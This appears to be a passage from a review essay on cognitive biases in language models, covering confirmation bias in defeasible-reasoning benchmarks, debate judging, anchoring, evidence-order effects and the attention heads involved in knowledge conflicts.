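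Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) report the opposite main finding in *DERELAB*. They tested defeasible reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that later information can overturn. Their program writes conversations about invented objects.

Suppose a kitylu is red, red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects are generally heavy. The model should answer "yes" when asked whether the kitylu is heavy. The next turn adds one fact, for example that the kitylu is an exception to the rule about red objects, and repeats the question. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a formal procedure determines the correct answer after every turn.

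This is an example of what Sadhu and colleagues call default reasoning. These conversations can also include irrelevant facts and claims from two experts, one more reliable than the other. In the other kind, inheritance reasoning, a property of a broad category also applies to its subcategories unless the text says otherwise. For instance, if tools are made of titanium, then a particular kind of tool is too.

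To measure confirmation bias, the researchers looked at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes". They compared how often it was right after an update that supported the conclusion and after one that defeated it:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

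| Model | Default, supporting | Default, defeating | Default gap | Inheritance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.31 |

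The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type that the researchers could test. Most of these 17 gaps were large, but the gap for Qwen3-32B with reasoning was 0.01, which is too small to matter.

However, a model that has answered "yes" only has to repeat that answer after a supporting update, while after a defeating update it has to change it. A model that repeated its last answer without reading the update would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a gap of 1. GPT-5.1's gap is close to 1 on default reasoning. The gap is good evidence that models fail to revise their conclusions, but it doesn't show that they give supporting evidence too much weight.

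The models usually recognised when an update weakened the conclusion. In default reasoning, they also had to say on each turn whether the new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but gave the right answer to the main question on only 20.3% of those turns. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues describe these models as knowing that the evidence counts against the conclusion but keeping it anyway.

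Some of these errors may instead come from ambiguity in the task. If the kitylu is an exception to the rule about red objects, one could conclude either that it isn't heavy or that there is no longer any reason to think it is. The benchmark treats a conclusion as defeated when the chain of reasoning behind it is blocked, so the expected answer is "no", and a model that changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown" would be marked wrong.

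GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. When the correct answer to a default-reasoning question changed during the conversation, it ended on its original, now wrong answer only 2% of the time. In inheritance reasoning, it also handled updates that overturned an earlier conclusion almost perfectly. GPT-5.1 seems to revise its answers less readily, since it ended on its original answer 43% of the time in default reasoning.

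### Whether the models just prefer "yes"

Both parts of the bias gap are measured after the model has answered "yes", so a general tendency to say "yes" could produce the gap. Sadhu and colleagues' analysis leaves out turns where the model has answered "no" and then reads a supporting update.

In a control, six models had to label the update before answering the main question. This should have narrowed the gap if the models were answering hastily, before considering what the new fact did. Instead, the gap stayed about the same for Gemma-4-31B and grew for the other five models. It rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and from −0.01 to 0.26 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose apparent lack of bias had depended on the order of the questions.

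The control shows that the gap doesn't depend on asking the main question first, but it can't rule out a preference for "yes", because "yes" was still the answer to be kept. It also didn't include GPT-5.1. Comparing the two kinds of reasoning gives better evidence against a simple preference for "yes". GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 71% of defeating updates in inheritance reasoning and after 3.5% in default reasoning, although the possible answers were the same. A general preference for "yes" should have lowered its accuracy in both, though such a preference might still matter when a model is unsure.

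The control also weakens the claim that models can identify evidence against their answers. When the models had to label defeating updates first, Gemma-4-31B's labelling accuracy fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. Their earlier accuracy apparently depended on working through the main question before labelling. The control did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two models with the widest gap between label and answer.

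On default reasoning, having Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between its accuracy after supporting updates and after defeating ones. Accuracy after defeating updates rose from 31% to 87%, while accuracy after supporting updates fell from 98% to 88%. This suggests that much of the original gap came from not working through the rules, since a model biased toward keeping its answer could have used the extra reasoning to justify it. But this is only one model, and GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a gap of 0.67 on default reasoning.

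### People and models as judges of a debate

Neither study tested people, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave both people and models arguments to judge. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

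Of the 507 people in the study, those in the main debate condition improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed in another condition, where a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true in some sessions and false in others. Among models with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

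People started slightly below chance on unfamiliar topics, so they had plenty to learn. The proprietary models mostly started above 84%, probably because they already knew many of the facts. The comparison therefore does not show that people are more open-minded.

Carro and colleagues also planted beliefs in some of the models, which bears more directly on bias. The system prompt gave each judge either a correct general view of the topic or a mistaken one, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement.

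| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct belief, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Mistaken belief, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Correct belief, one adviser | 92% | 75% |
| Mistaken belief, one adviser | 11% | 21% |

After reading the same debates, the two groups moved slightly further apart, as the students in the 1979 experiment reported doing. Claude's shifts were small, about ten judgments in 200 for the group with the mistaken belief. The shifts were larger in panels of three Claude judges. After the debate but before the judges discussed it, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among those with the correct belief and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among those with the mistaken one.

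Other models did not all follow this pattern. The accuracy of judges with a mistaken belief also fell with GPT-5.2, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but rose with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Some may have followed the first instruction more closely than the second, so their answers may show how well they played the assigned role rather than how they weighed the arguments.

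With a single adviser, Claude moved away from the planted belief in both groups. Debate may work differently because it always gives the judge an argument for the side it started on. Having some support for the original answer may also have made the difference with Xie and colleagues' documents.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The DERELAB measure counts it as correct to keep an answer after agreement and to change it after disagreement. In Kumaran and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 12B, with its answer shown, always kept it after agreement and changed it 39% of the time after disagreement, so the measure would give a gap of 0.61 between the two scores. With the answer hidden, the gap would be about 0.15. By this measure, the model that overreacts to opposing advice appears to have confirmation bias. The measure is too strict here, because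 a confident model should often ignore weak advice, but the calculation shows how the same behaviour can be reported as either overreaction or confirmation bias.

DERELAB also leaves the model's earlier answers in the conversation, as in Kumaran and colleagues' "shown" condition. Hiding Gemma's first answer more than doubled how often it switched after opposing advice, so visible answers could explain a good part of the gap in some models. They would explain less in a model like GPT-4o, which mostly followed opposing advice whether its first answer was visible or hidden.

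The evidence itself probably matters more. When an adviser says "a", the model can adopt that answer without further reasoning. When the evidence is a fact about an invented object, the model has to work out the new answer through a chain of rules. If it loses track, it can easily repeat its previous answer, which is still in the context. Qwen3-32B's improvement with reasoning fits this account, as does GPT-5.1's much better record on inheritance, where the updates are simpler. On this view, models change their answers too easily when they are given a new one, and too slowly when they have to derive it themselves.

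A choice between "yes", "no" and "unknown" can hide a change in confidence. A model whose confidence in "yes" drops from 95% to 60% still answers "yes", and DERELAB counts that as no revision. Hiding the model's earlier answers from it in these conversations, and recording the probabilities of all three replies, would show how much of the gap remains.

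## Anchors and the order in which evidence arrives

A model's own first answer can hold a later answer in place. An irrelevant number can have a similar effect, which psychologists call anchoring: a number shown first pulls a later estimate towards it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In a typical experiment, one group says whether Norway has more or fewer than 500 fjords, another says whether it has more or fewer than 2,500, and everyone then estimates the number. The anchoring index measures the size of the pull:

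anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the two medians are 1,700 and 900, the index is 800 / 2,000 = 0.4. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

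### Two explanations of anchoring in people

The older explanation is insufficient adjustment. Someone who has just considered 2,500 fjords decides that number is too high and works downwards, stopping at the first number that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 500 works upwards and stops in the same way, so the two estimates end up at opposite ends of the plausible range.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation in 1997, called selective accessibility. To decide whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, people consider the possibility that it has about that many. This brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as how jagged the coast is, and those facts are easier to retrieve when people estimate the actual number. This is a form of expectation-driven salience, with the anchor as a temporary hypothesis, but people don't need to believe the anchor, and the evidence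 comes from memory instead of a document.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in a language model. If the model adjusts too little, its written reasoning should start near the anchor and move away, and longer reasoning should weaken the effect. If selective accessibility is right, a high anchor should raise the probability the model gives to sentences that suggest a high answer, even when nobody asks for a number.

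A model might also just be more likely to repeat digits already in its context. An experimenter could check this by giving the anchor as either "7.3 kilometres" or "7,300 metres" and asking for an answer in metres. Both anchors describe the same length, so they should affect the answer similarly if the model is retrieving relevant facts, but differently if it is copying digits.

### How strongly models anchor

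Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 60 questions with a comparison like the one about fjords. On another 40 questions, the prompt instead opened with an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." The table shows results for six of the models. The last column gives the average difference between a model's answers with and without the irrelevant sentence, as a share of its answer without the sentence.

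| Model | Anchoring index after a comparison | Change after a slot-machine number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 0.321 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 11% |

These figures probably overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index for each question, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor counted the same as one that moved towards it. The last column has the same problem and also includes random variation between runs.

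Models anchor much less when they know the answer. In Bose's *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the median anchoring index for the open model gpt-oss-120b was exactly 0 for real facts but between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities. As Bose points out, anchoring on invented quantities may be rational. If someone asks whether an invented commodity costs more or less than 800, that number is the only clue to the price.

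This defence fails if the prompt says that the number is random. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) presented anchors as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. The anchors were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and Jhang used logarithms in the index so that it compared ratios. The index was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, which means the model came close to repeating the random number, but only 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b. It was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Screening suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, so its low score is weak evidence of what it would do when unsure.

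A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its accuracy does. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that less confident Llama and Qwen models anchored more, regardless of their accuracy. An irrelevant number should not move even a very unsure reader, but both explanations of human anchoring predict that uncertainty increases its effect. An unsure person has a wider range of plausible values in which to stop adjusting, and fewer known facts to compete with those the anchor brings to mind.

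Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that anchoring did not reliably fall as models reasoned for longer, which counts against insufficient adjustment. The study gave seven models management decisions with and without an irrelevant number. Their choices moved towards the number by an average of 16% of the answer scale, and by between 11% and 20% depending on the model. Huang and colleagues did find the least anchoring in reasoning models, but those models also differed from the others in ways besides reasoning. Kraishan's evidence is limited too, because the study used only five anchoring questions and most models' reasoning varied little in length.

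Kraishan also tested five other biases, and anchoring was the only one that the models showed in the same direction as people. On the five confirmation bias questions, all seven models leaned the opposite way on average. This result was not statistically reliable with so few questions, but it is a reason not to treat anchoring as a sign of confirmation bias in general.

### What happens to the anchor inside the model

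Huang and colleagues studied anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B, using ten questions on which the model had anchored. They disrupted the prompt, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the model's answer. Activations at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens early in the model's processing.

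Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that the location of anchoring depends on the model. They put a slot-machine number before each of 100 multiple-choice questions and compared each prompt with a version that had a string of Xs in place of the number. They then searched for the connections between components that made the anchor's option more competitive with the correct one. These connections were mostly in early layers in Llama but in middle and late layers in Qwen.

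About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high anchors. Connections chosen using low anchors also accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as connections chosen using high anchors did. This would make sense if the model favoured any number it had already processed, which the task made easy because the anchor was always one of the nine options. But a model could also use the same connections to retrieve both facts that suggest a low answer and facts that suggest a high one. Neither study measured whether an anchor made such facts more probable, so they don't test selective accessibility in models.

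The written reasoning doesn't settle it either. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it anchored less. They suggest that other information in the reasoning dilutes the anchor. But the model may have mentioned the anchor less because the anchor had less influence to begin with.

### How order can look like loyalty to a belief

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the conclusion, because the log-odds add up to the same total in any order. A reader shows a primacy effect if early evidence counts for more, and a recency effect if late evidence does. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014), researchers widely link primacy to confirmation bias, although its causes are unclear.

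Primacy and belief-consistent weighing are easy to confuse when the first document creates the belief. Suppose a model starts by giving a claim a 50% probability, then reads two documents, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against the claim. The table shows the final probability for three readers.

| Reader | For, then for | For, then against | Against, then for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
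| Half weight to whatever comes second | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Half weight to evidence against its current belief | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

A model with a primacy effect gives more weight to what it reads first. Even if it favours no particular belief, it can seem to discount opposing evidence because that evidence came second. The minimum control is therefore to present the same documents in both orders. If the answers differ, the model is not weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

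When a belief comes from training, testing both orders of the documents is enough to distinguish confirmation bias from a primacy effect. A model with confirmation bias will favour the side that fits its belief in either order, while a model with a primacy effect will favour whichever side came first. When the first document created the belief, both biases produce the same pair of answers across the two orders, as the table shows. The experimenter then also needs sequences in which the two documents agree. In those sequences, only a model with a primacy effect will discount the second document, since that document supports the belief.

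The structure of a transformer can bias it towards early text. A causal mask lets each token draw only on earlier tokens, so the first document can influence how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* explains that extra layers amplify this bias because the model uses the early parts of its input more often. Position encodings, which represent where each token is, can partly counteract this by strengthening the links between nearby words. Training data can also create position biases.

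### Position effects without a belief to defend

Igoe and colleagues tested the effect of position separately from that of belief. They put one biological finding in the first, fourth, seventh or tenth of ten slots and filled the rest with neutral text, so no earlier evidence could affect how the model treated the finding. In four models, the finding moved the answer further when it came first than it did on average in the three later slots. In one of these models, the finding had about as much influence in the last slot as in the first, so comparing only those two slots would have missed the effect.

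Several other studies also found primacy:

- In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 favoured early items across the test conditions, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold.
- In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answered questions about images using retrieved documents. They were 16 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the useful document came first than when it came last.
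- *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that they retained early information better than later information that conflicted with it.

But models don't always give more weight to what they read first. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models choosing between conflicting sources generally did better when the more recent source came later in the prompt. Gemma was accurate in either order, while some Qwen3 models were more sensitive to the order. In coin-flip experiments, models have also given older flips less weight. A test that uses only one order could therefore make the same model seem to overweight early evidence in one task and late evidence in another.

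Minor changes to a prompt can also change the size of the order effect. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports order effects of 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points in two 27-billion-parameter models. The researchers tested whether organising the evidence by source would reduce these effects, but even a sham version of that change reduced them to 16.0 and 11.7 points.

### Strong evidence first in a courtroom

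In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order with more realistic evidence. They split records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of testimony. A separate model rated how strongly each piece supported or contradicted guilt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then acted as the court and chose whether to convict after each of three rounds. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

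Conviction rates were higher when the strongest evidence for guilt came first, and they fell sharply when weak evidence followed it. The order of the evidence still affected the models when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias and compare it to motivated updating in people. They think the models discount weak later evidence when it contradicts a commitment based on earlier evidence.

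Part of this pattern reflects how much of the evidence the model has read, rather than bias. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases when the strongest evidence came first and 21.9% when it came last, but it had read different evidence in the two conditions. Only the final round, when the model has all the evidence, gives a fair comparison.

The fall in convictions doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well either. A model that discounted the later evidence would keep convicting. If some of that evidence pointed to innocence, the fall may have been correct. If all of it pointed weakly to guilt, the conviction rate should have risen slightly, so a fall would be an error, but one that moved the model away from its first impression.

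A model could make that error by averaging evidence instead of adding it up. Suppose it starts at 50% and reads two pieces of testimony, the first with a likelihood ratio of 9 and the second with a ratio of 1.5. An unbiased reader would rise to 90% after the first piece and 93% after the second. A reader who averaged the logarithms of the two ratios would also reach 90% after the first, but would then drop to 79%.

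People sometimes react similarly, believing a claim less after hearing a weak argument for it, which is known as the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains this through what listeners infer about the speaker. Jurors may reasonably suspect that a prosecutor who offers a flimsy argument has nothing better. Participants in that study also showed strong order effects, apparently because they gave extra weight to the most recent evidence. So the courtroom result is good evidence that models are sensitive to order, but it gives little reason to think they are defending a belief.

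### When the question comes

The courtroom models gave a verdict after every round, which may have affected the result. People can show either primacy or recency, possibly depending on whether they update their beliefs as the evidence arrives or only at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) found that the timing of the question matters for models too, but that many models show the opposite position bias to people. The biases were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

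An experimenter therefore can't assume that a design from human psychology will produce the same order effect in a model. Asking after every document also leaves the model's earlier answers in its context, where they can influence later ones. It would be safer to test both asking after every document and asking once at the end, with the documents in both orders under each schedule.

Putting the question before the evidence causes a separate problem. Ok and Lee (2026) found that models scored over 14 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions when the relevant passage came before the question and options than when it came after. They traced this to the causal mask, which stops the answer options' tokens from drawing on a passage that comes later. A model might therefore seem to ignore evidence only because the evidence came after the options.

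### Which studies control for order

Cheng and colleagues presented the same evidence in both orders, as did *What Counts as Evidence?* and *When Text and Numbers Disagree*. Igoe and colleagues placed a single finding at different points in neutral text. Their design is better for measuring the effect of position alone, but it can't show how a model treats opposing evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues' study of advice and Sadhu and colleagues' study of invented objects avoided the problem in another way. In each, supporting and opposing evidence came after the model's answer, so a general tendency to neglect later text would have weakened both kinds. Primacy alone therefore can't explain why the models treated them differently.

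## Whether expected or surprising evidence gets more attention inside the model

Even a study that controls for order can only show that a model gave some evidence too little weight. Expectation-driven salience and surprise-driven attention are claims about how that happens as a reader takes in the evidence. Psychologists have to infer this process from eye movements and reaction times, but researchers with an open model can record and change its internal values.

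### Why surprise should attract attention

In predictive processing, the brain passes on mainly its prediction errors. It weights each error by its precision, meaning how reliable it expects the signal to be. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of variance. *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares this weighting to the Kalman gain, an engineering rule for combining an estimate with a noisy measurement:

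new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = precision of measurement / (precision of measurement + precision of old estimate)

Suppose you think a room is at 20°C, give or take 2 degrees, and a thermometer that is also accurate to about 2 degrees reads 26. Your estimate and the thermometer are equally precise, so K is one half and your new estimate is 23. If the thermometer is only accurate to about 4 degrees, K falls to 0.2 and the estimate rises only to 21.2. A reading of 20 would not change the estimate.

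The brain learns from errors, so it makes sense for it to attend to surprising things. *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on why people enjoy video games, adds that people pay more attention when an observation violates a confident prediction, and typically ignore errors in predictions they were unsure of. But a firm belief also makes K smaller, so people can attend closely to surprising evidence and still update little. For example, someone who is certain that a friend is abroad may be startled to see her in the street, look twice, and conclude that it was someone else.

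Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure surprise by how much new data change an observer's beliefs:

S = ∫ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)] dM

Here D is the data and M ranges over the hypotheses the observer is considering. For a single claim with prior p and posterior p′, this becomes

S = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In the earlier example, a reader's belief rises from 0.75 to 0.857 after supporting evidence, or falls to 0.60 after equally strong opposing evidence. The surprise is 0.050 "wows" (Itti and Baldi's unit) in the first case and 0.078 in the second. If attention increases with surprise, evidence against a belief should get more attention.

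Bayesian surprise differs from surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to a piece of text before reading it. A random serial number in a laboratory report has high surprisal, but its Bayesian surprise is close to zero because it gives the reader no information about whether the product works. Itti and Baldi make the same point about a screen of randomly coloured pixels, which soon stops being surprising even though each exact pattern is improbable.

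They tested the idea by tracking the eyes of eight people watching video clips. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. Surprising places were fairly rare, so random gaze shifts would probably have landed on them less than half the time. The surprise measure also predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best one, which was based on visual outliers. But it covered only low-level features such as colour and movement, not what the viewers believed about the scene, so we can infer little from the result about how people treat a study that contradicts their politics.

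### Why the expected can win instead

In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who also wrote the post about coyotes and polar bears, describes how a strong expectation can persist despite evidence against it. People perceive a mixture of raw experience and context, including their prior beliefs. Someone with a severe phobia of dogs can spend an hour with a calm, friendly Rottweiler, find it terrifying, and take that experience as further evidence that dogs are dangerous. Alexander calls this a trapped prior, because even evidence against the belief strengthens it.

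A Bayesian reader with a strong prior would still become less convinced of danger after meeting a calm dog. Suppose the phobic person's odds that a dog is dangerous are 4 to 1, and a dog is half as likely to be calm if it is dangerous as if it isn't. The odds should fall to 2 to 1. If the person instead perceives the meeting as 2-to-1 evidence of danger and multiplies the original odds by that, the odds rise to 8 to 1. The person has counted the prior twice, much like the readers in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulations who forgot why they trusted a source.

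Alexander argues that trapped priors can form without emotion, although emotion can make them worse, so a program could have them too. One of his main examples, the 1979 death penalty experiment, is less convincing. He treats it as a clear sign of trapped priors, but researchers who measured attitudes before and after did not find that the two sides moved apart.

*The Perceptual Prediction Paradox* (Press, Kok and Yon, 2019) describes two well-supported psychological theories that can't both be completely right. In one, the brain favours expected input, which makes perception more accurate when the senses are noisy. In the other, it suppresses expected input to leave room for new information, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Press and colleagues propose that the brain does both in turn. Perception first favours what is likely, then highlights an event if it was surprising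 enough and the signal was clear enough to trust. In one experiment they cite, expected events seemed more intense 50 milliseconds after they appeared, but by 200 milliseconds unexpected events did.

Later experiments on people have had mixed results. *Faster But Less Precise* reports that people process expected events faster but encode them less precisely. *Violated predictions enhance the representational fidelity of visual features in perception* found that people process unexpected events faster and encode them more precisely, while *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events* supports an advantage for expected events. So even for human vision, predictive processing does not settle whether expected or surprising events stand out more.

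It is also unclear how much of this should carry over to a language model. A post on the blog Putanumonit traces confirmation bias to the need to act. In its account, the brain prepares the body for what it expects, and changing course wastes that preparation, so the brain interprets ambiguous evidence in a way that lets it carry on. According to the post, this wouldn't apply to an AI that only observes the world and makes predictions. A model answering one question is close to that case. The explanation might partly apply to an agent halfway through a long task, because changing course would mean abandoning its plan, even though it has no body to prepare.

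### What attention means in a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. At a given position, an attention head works as follows:

1. It multiplies the current vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q. It multiplies the vectors at the current and earlier positions by two other learned matrices, which gives each position a key, k, and a value, v.
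2. It scores each position by how well its key matches the query: q·k/√d, where d is the length of these vectors. Dividing by √d stops long vectors from producing extreme scores.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are therefore positive and add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds it to the current vector.

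The attention weights are softmax(q·k/√d). With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the last score rose to 2, the first position's weight would drop to 42%, even though its own score had not changed. So a document can lose attention just because another document becomes a better match for the query.

The attention formula has no term for surprise or agreement. When a model reads "The capital of Poland is London" and then a question about Poland's capital, a query for a city's name could match "London" as well as it would match "Warsaw". Training might still produce heads that attend more to one kind of evidence. The vector at each position can carry information about what the model predicted there, so a head could learn to attend to words that fit the prediction or to words that contradict it. Experiments are needed to show which of these happened,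 if either.

The word "attention" is also misleading. *A World Unto Itself* distinguishes two meanings: turning towards something to learn more about it, and giving a signal more influence because it seems reliable. A transformer does neither in the human sense when it reads a prompt. It processes every token, interesting or not, and each head has its own set of attention weights. A high weight on a token in one head doesn't mean that the token makes the answer more likely, because the effect depends on the token's value vector and on what later layers do with it.

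Researchers test an attention head's causal influence by changing something and measuring the effect on the output. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares the effects of two changes. The researchers first swap one noun in a sentence for another and record how the surprisal of every possible next word changes. They then keep the original sentence, force a head to attend to one noun instead of the other, and record the changes again. If the second set of changes closely follows the first, the head's attention affects the output in the way its apparent role would suggest.

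### Heads that attend to the expected word

In *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Ryu (2023) looked for attention heads that favour plausible nouns in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. The sentences described, for example, a plate or a letter that a butler accidentally shattered. Ryu measured how much attention each head gave to the noun at the word "shattered". About 18 heads gave more attention to the plausible noun, such as the plate, in over 70% of cases, and two of them did so in 95%.

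As a group, these heads affected the model's predictions. GPT-2's surprisal at the verb was normally 4.8 bits higher after an implausible noun than after a plausible one. The gap fell to 0.8 bits when Ryu removed the plausibility heads, but only to 2.4 bits when she removed the same number of heads at random. But the most influential head was not especially good at detecting plausible nouns. Removing it made GPT-2 worse at predicting words in general, including in a Hans Christian Andersen story.

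This is the most direct evidence here that expected input gets more attention, but it is far from showing that evidence gets more attention because it is expected. Ryu selected heads that favoured plausible nouns, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-2's heads favour plausible or implausible nouns overall. Plausibility here also meant how well a noun fit a verb, rather than how well evidence fit a belief.

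### More attention, less influence

Other researchers have given models a false statement and traced what determines whether the answer comes from that statement or from training. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick did this with capital cities and found attention heads that supported one source or the other. Ortu and colleagues later found that boosting a few heads made models much more likely to give the true answer, and suggested that these heads suppress false statements.

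Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended this work in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. A typical prompt told GPT-2 to redefine the official language of Australia as Indonesian, then repeated the sentence without its last word for the model to fill in. The researchers multiplied the attention that two heads gave to the false word by various factors. The table shows how many of the 10,000 prompts GPT-2 then completed with the true word. In the second row, the false statement had a different sentence structure from the sentence to be completed.

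| Attention multiplied by | 0 | 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence structure | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Different structure | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |

These heads lower the probability of the words they attend to, so up to a point, the more they attended to the false word, the less often GPT-2 repeated it. Someone who looked only at attention weights might have concluded that the heads were making the false word more likely. One of them appears to be one of Ryu's plausibility heads, since it has the same layer and head number. If so, attention to an expected word does not necessarily make that word more likely either.

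Campregher and colleagues then put the true word in the prompt instead. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the heads' attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Boosting the heads should have done no harm if they suppressed only falsehoods, so they seem to suppress copying in general, not just the copying of claims the model disbelieves.

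The prompts also explain much of the large gains in the table. In 62% of them, the subject of the sentence contained the right answer, so GPT-2 could copy it from there. With attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time on those prompts and 23% on the rest, where it often gave neither answer. Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, relied less on such hints, but without them, boosting attention raised its true answers only from about 30% to 40%.

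GPT-2 gave the true answer about five times as often when the two sentences had different structures, even before anyone changed its attention heads. Some of these heads, called induction heads, find earlier text that matches the current text and copy what came next. A false word is unexpected when it first appears, but the model can easily predict that word when the same sentence starts again. Text can therefore gain influence by being easy to predict, even if it doesn't fit anything the model learned about the world. This bias would favour whichever side's documents shared the question's wording.

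### Heads change roles

Jin and colleagues divided the relevant heads into "memory heads", which promote the trained answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the same head can do both. They removed heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, while it answered questions about capital cities. The prompt contained a false answer, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph.

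When the false answer came in a sentence, removing any one of four heads raised that answer's probability by 0.11 to 0.18, so those heads had apparently been supporting the trained answer. When it came in a paragraph, removing either of two of those heads still raised its probability, by 0.04 and 0.08. Removing either of the other two lowered it, by 0.17 and 0.13, so these heads were now helping the false answer. Campregher and colleagues saw a similar change across topics in Pythia-6.9B, where two heads supported the true word for some kinds of question and the false word for others, and their average effect was near zero.

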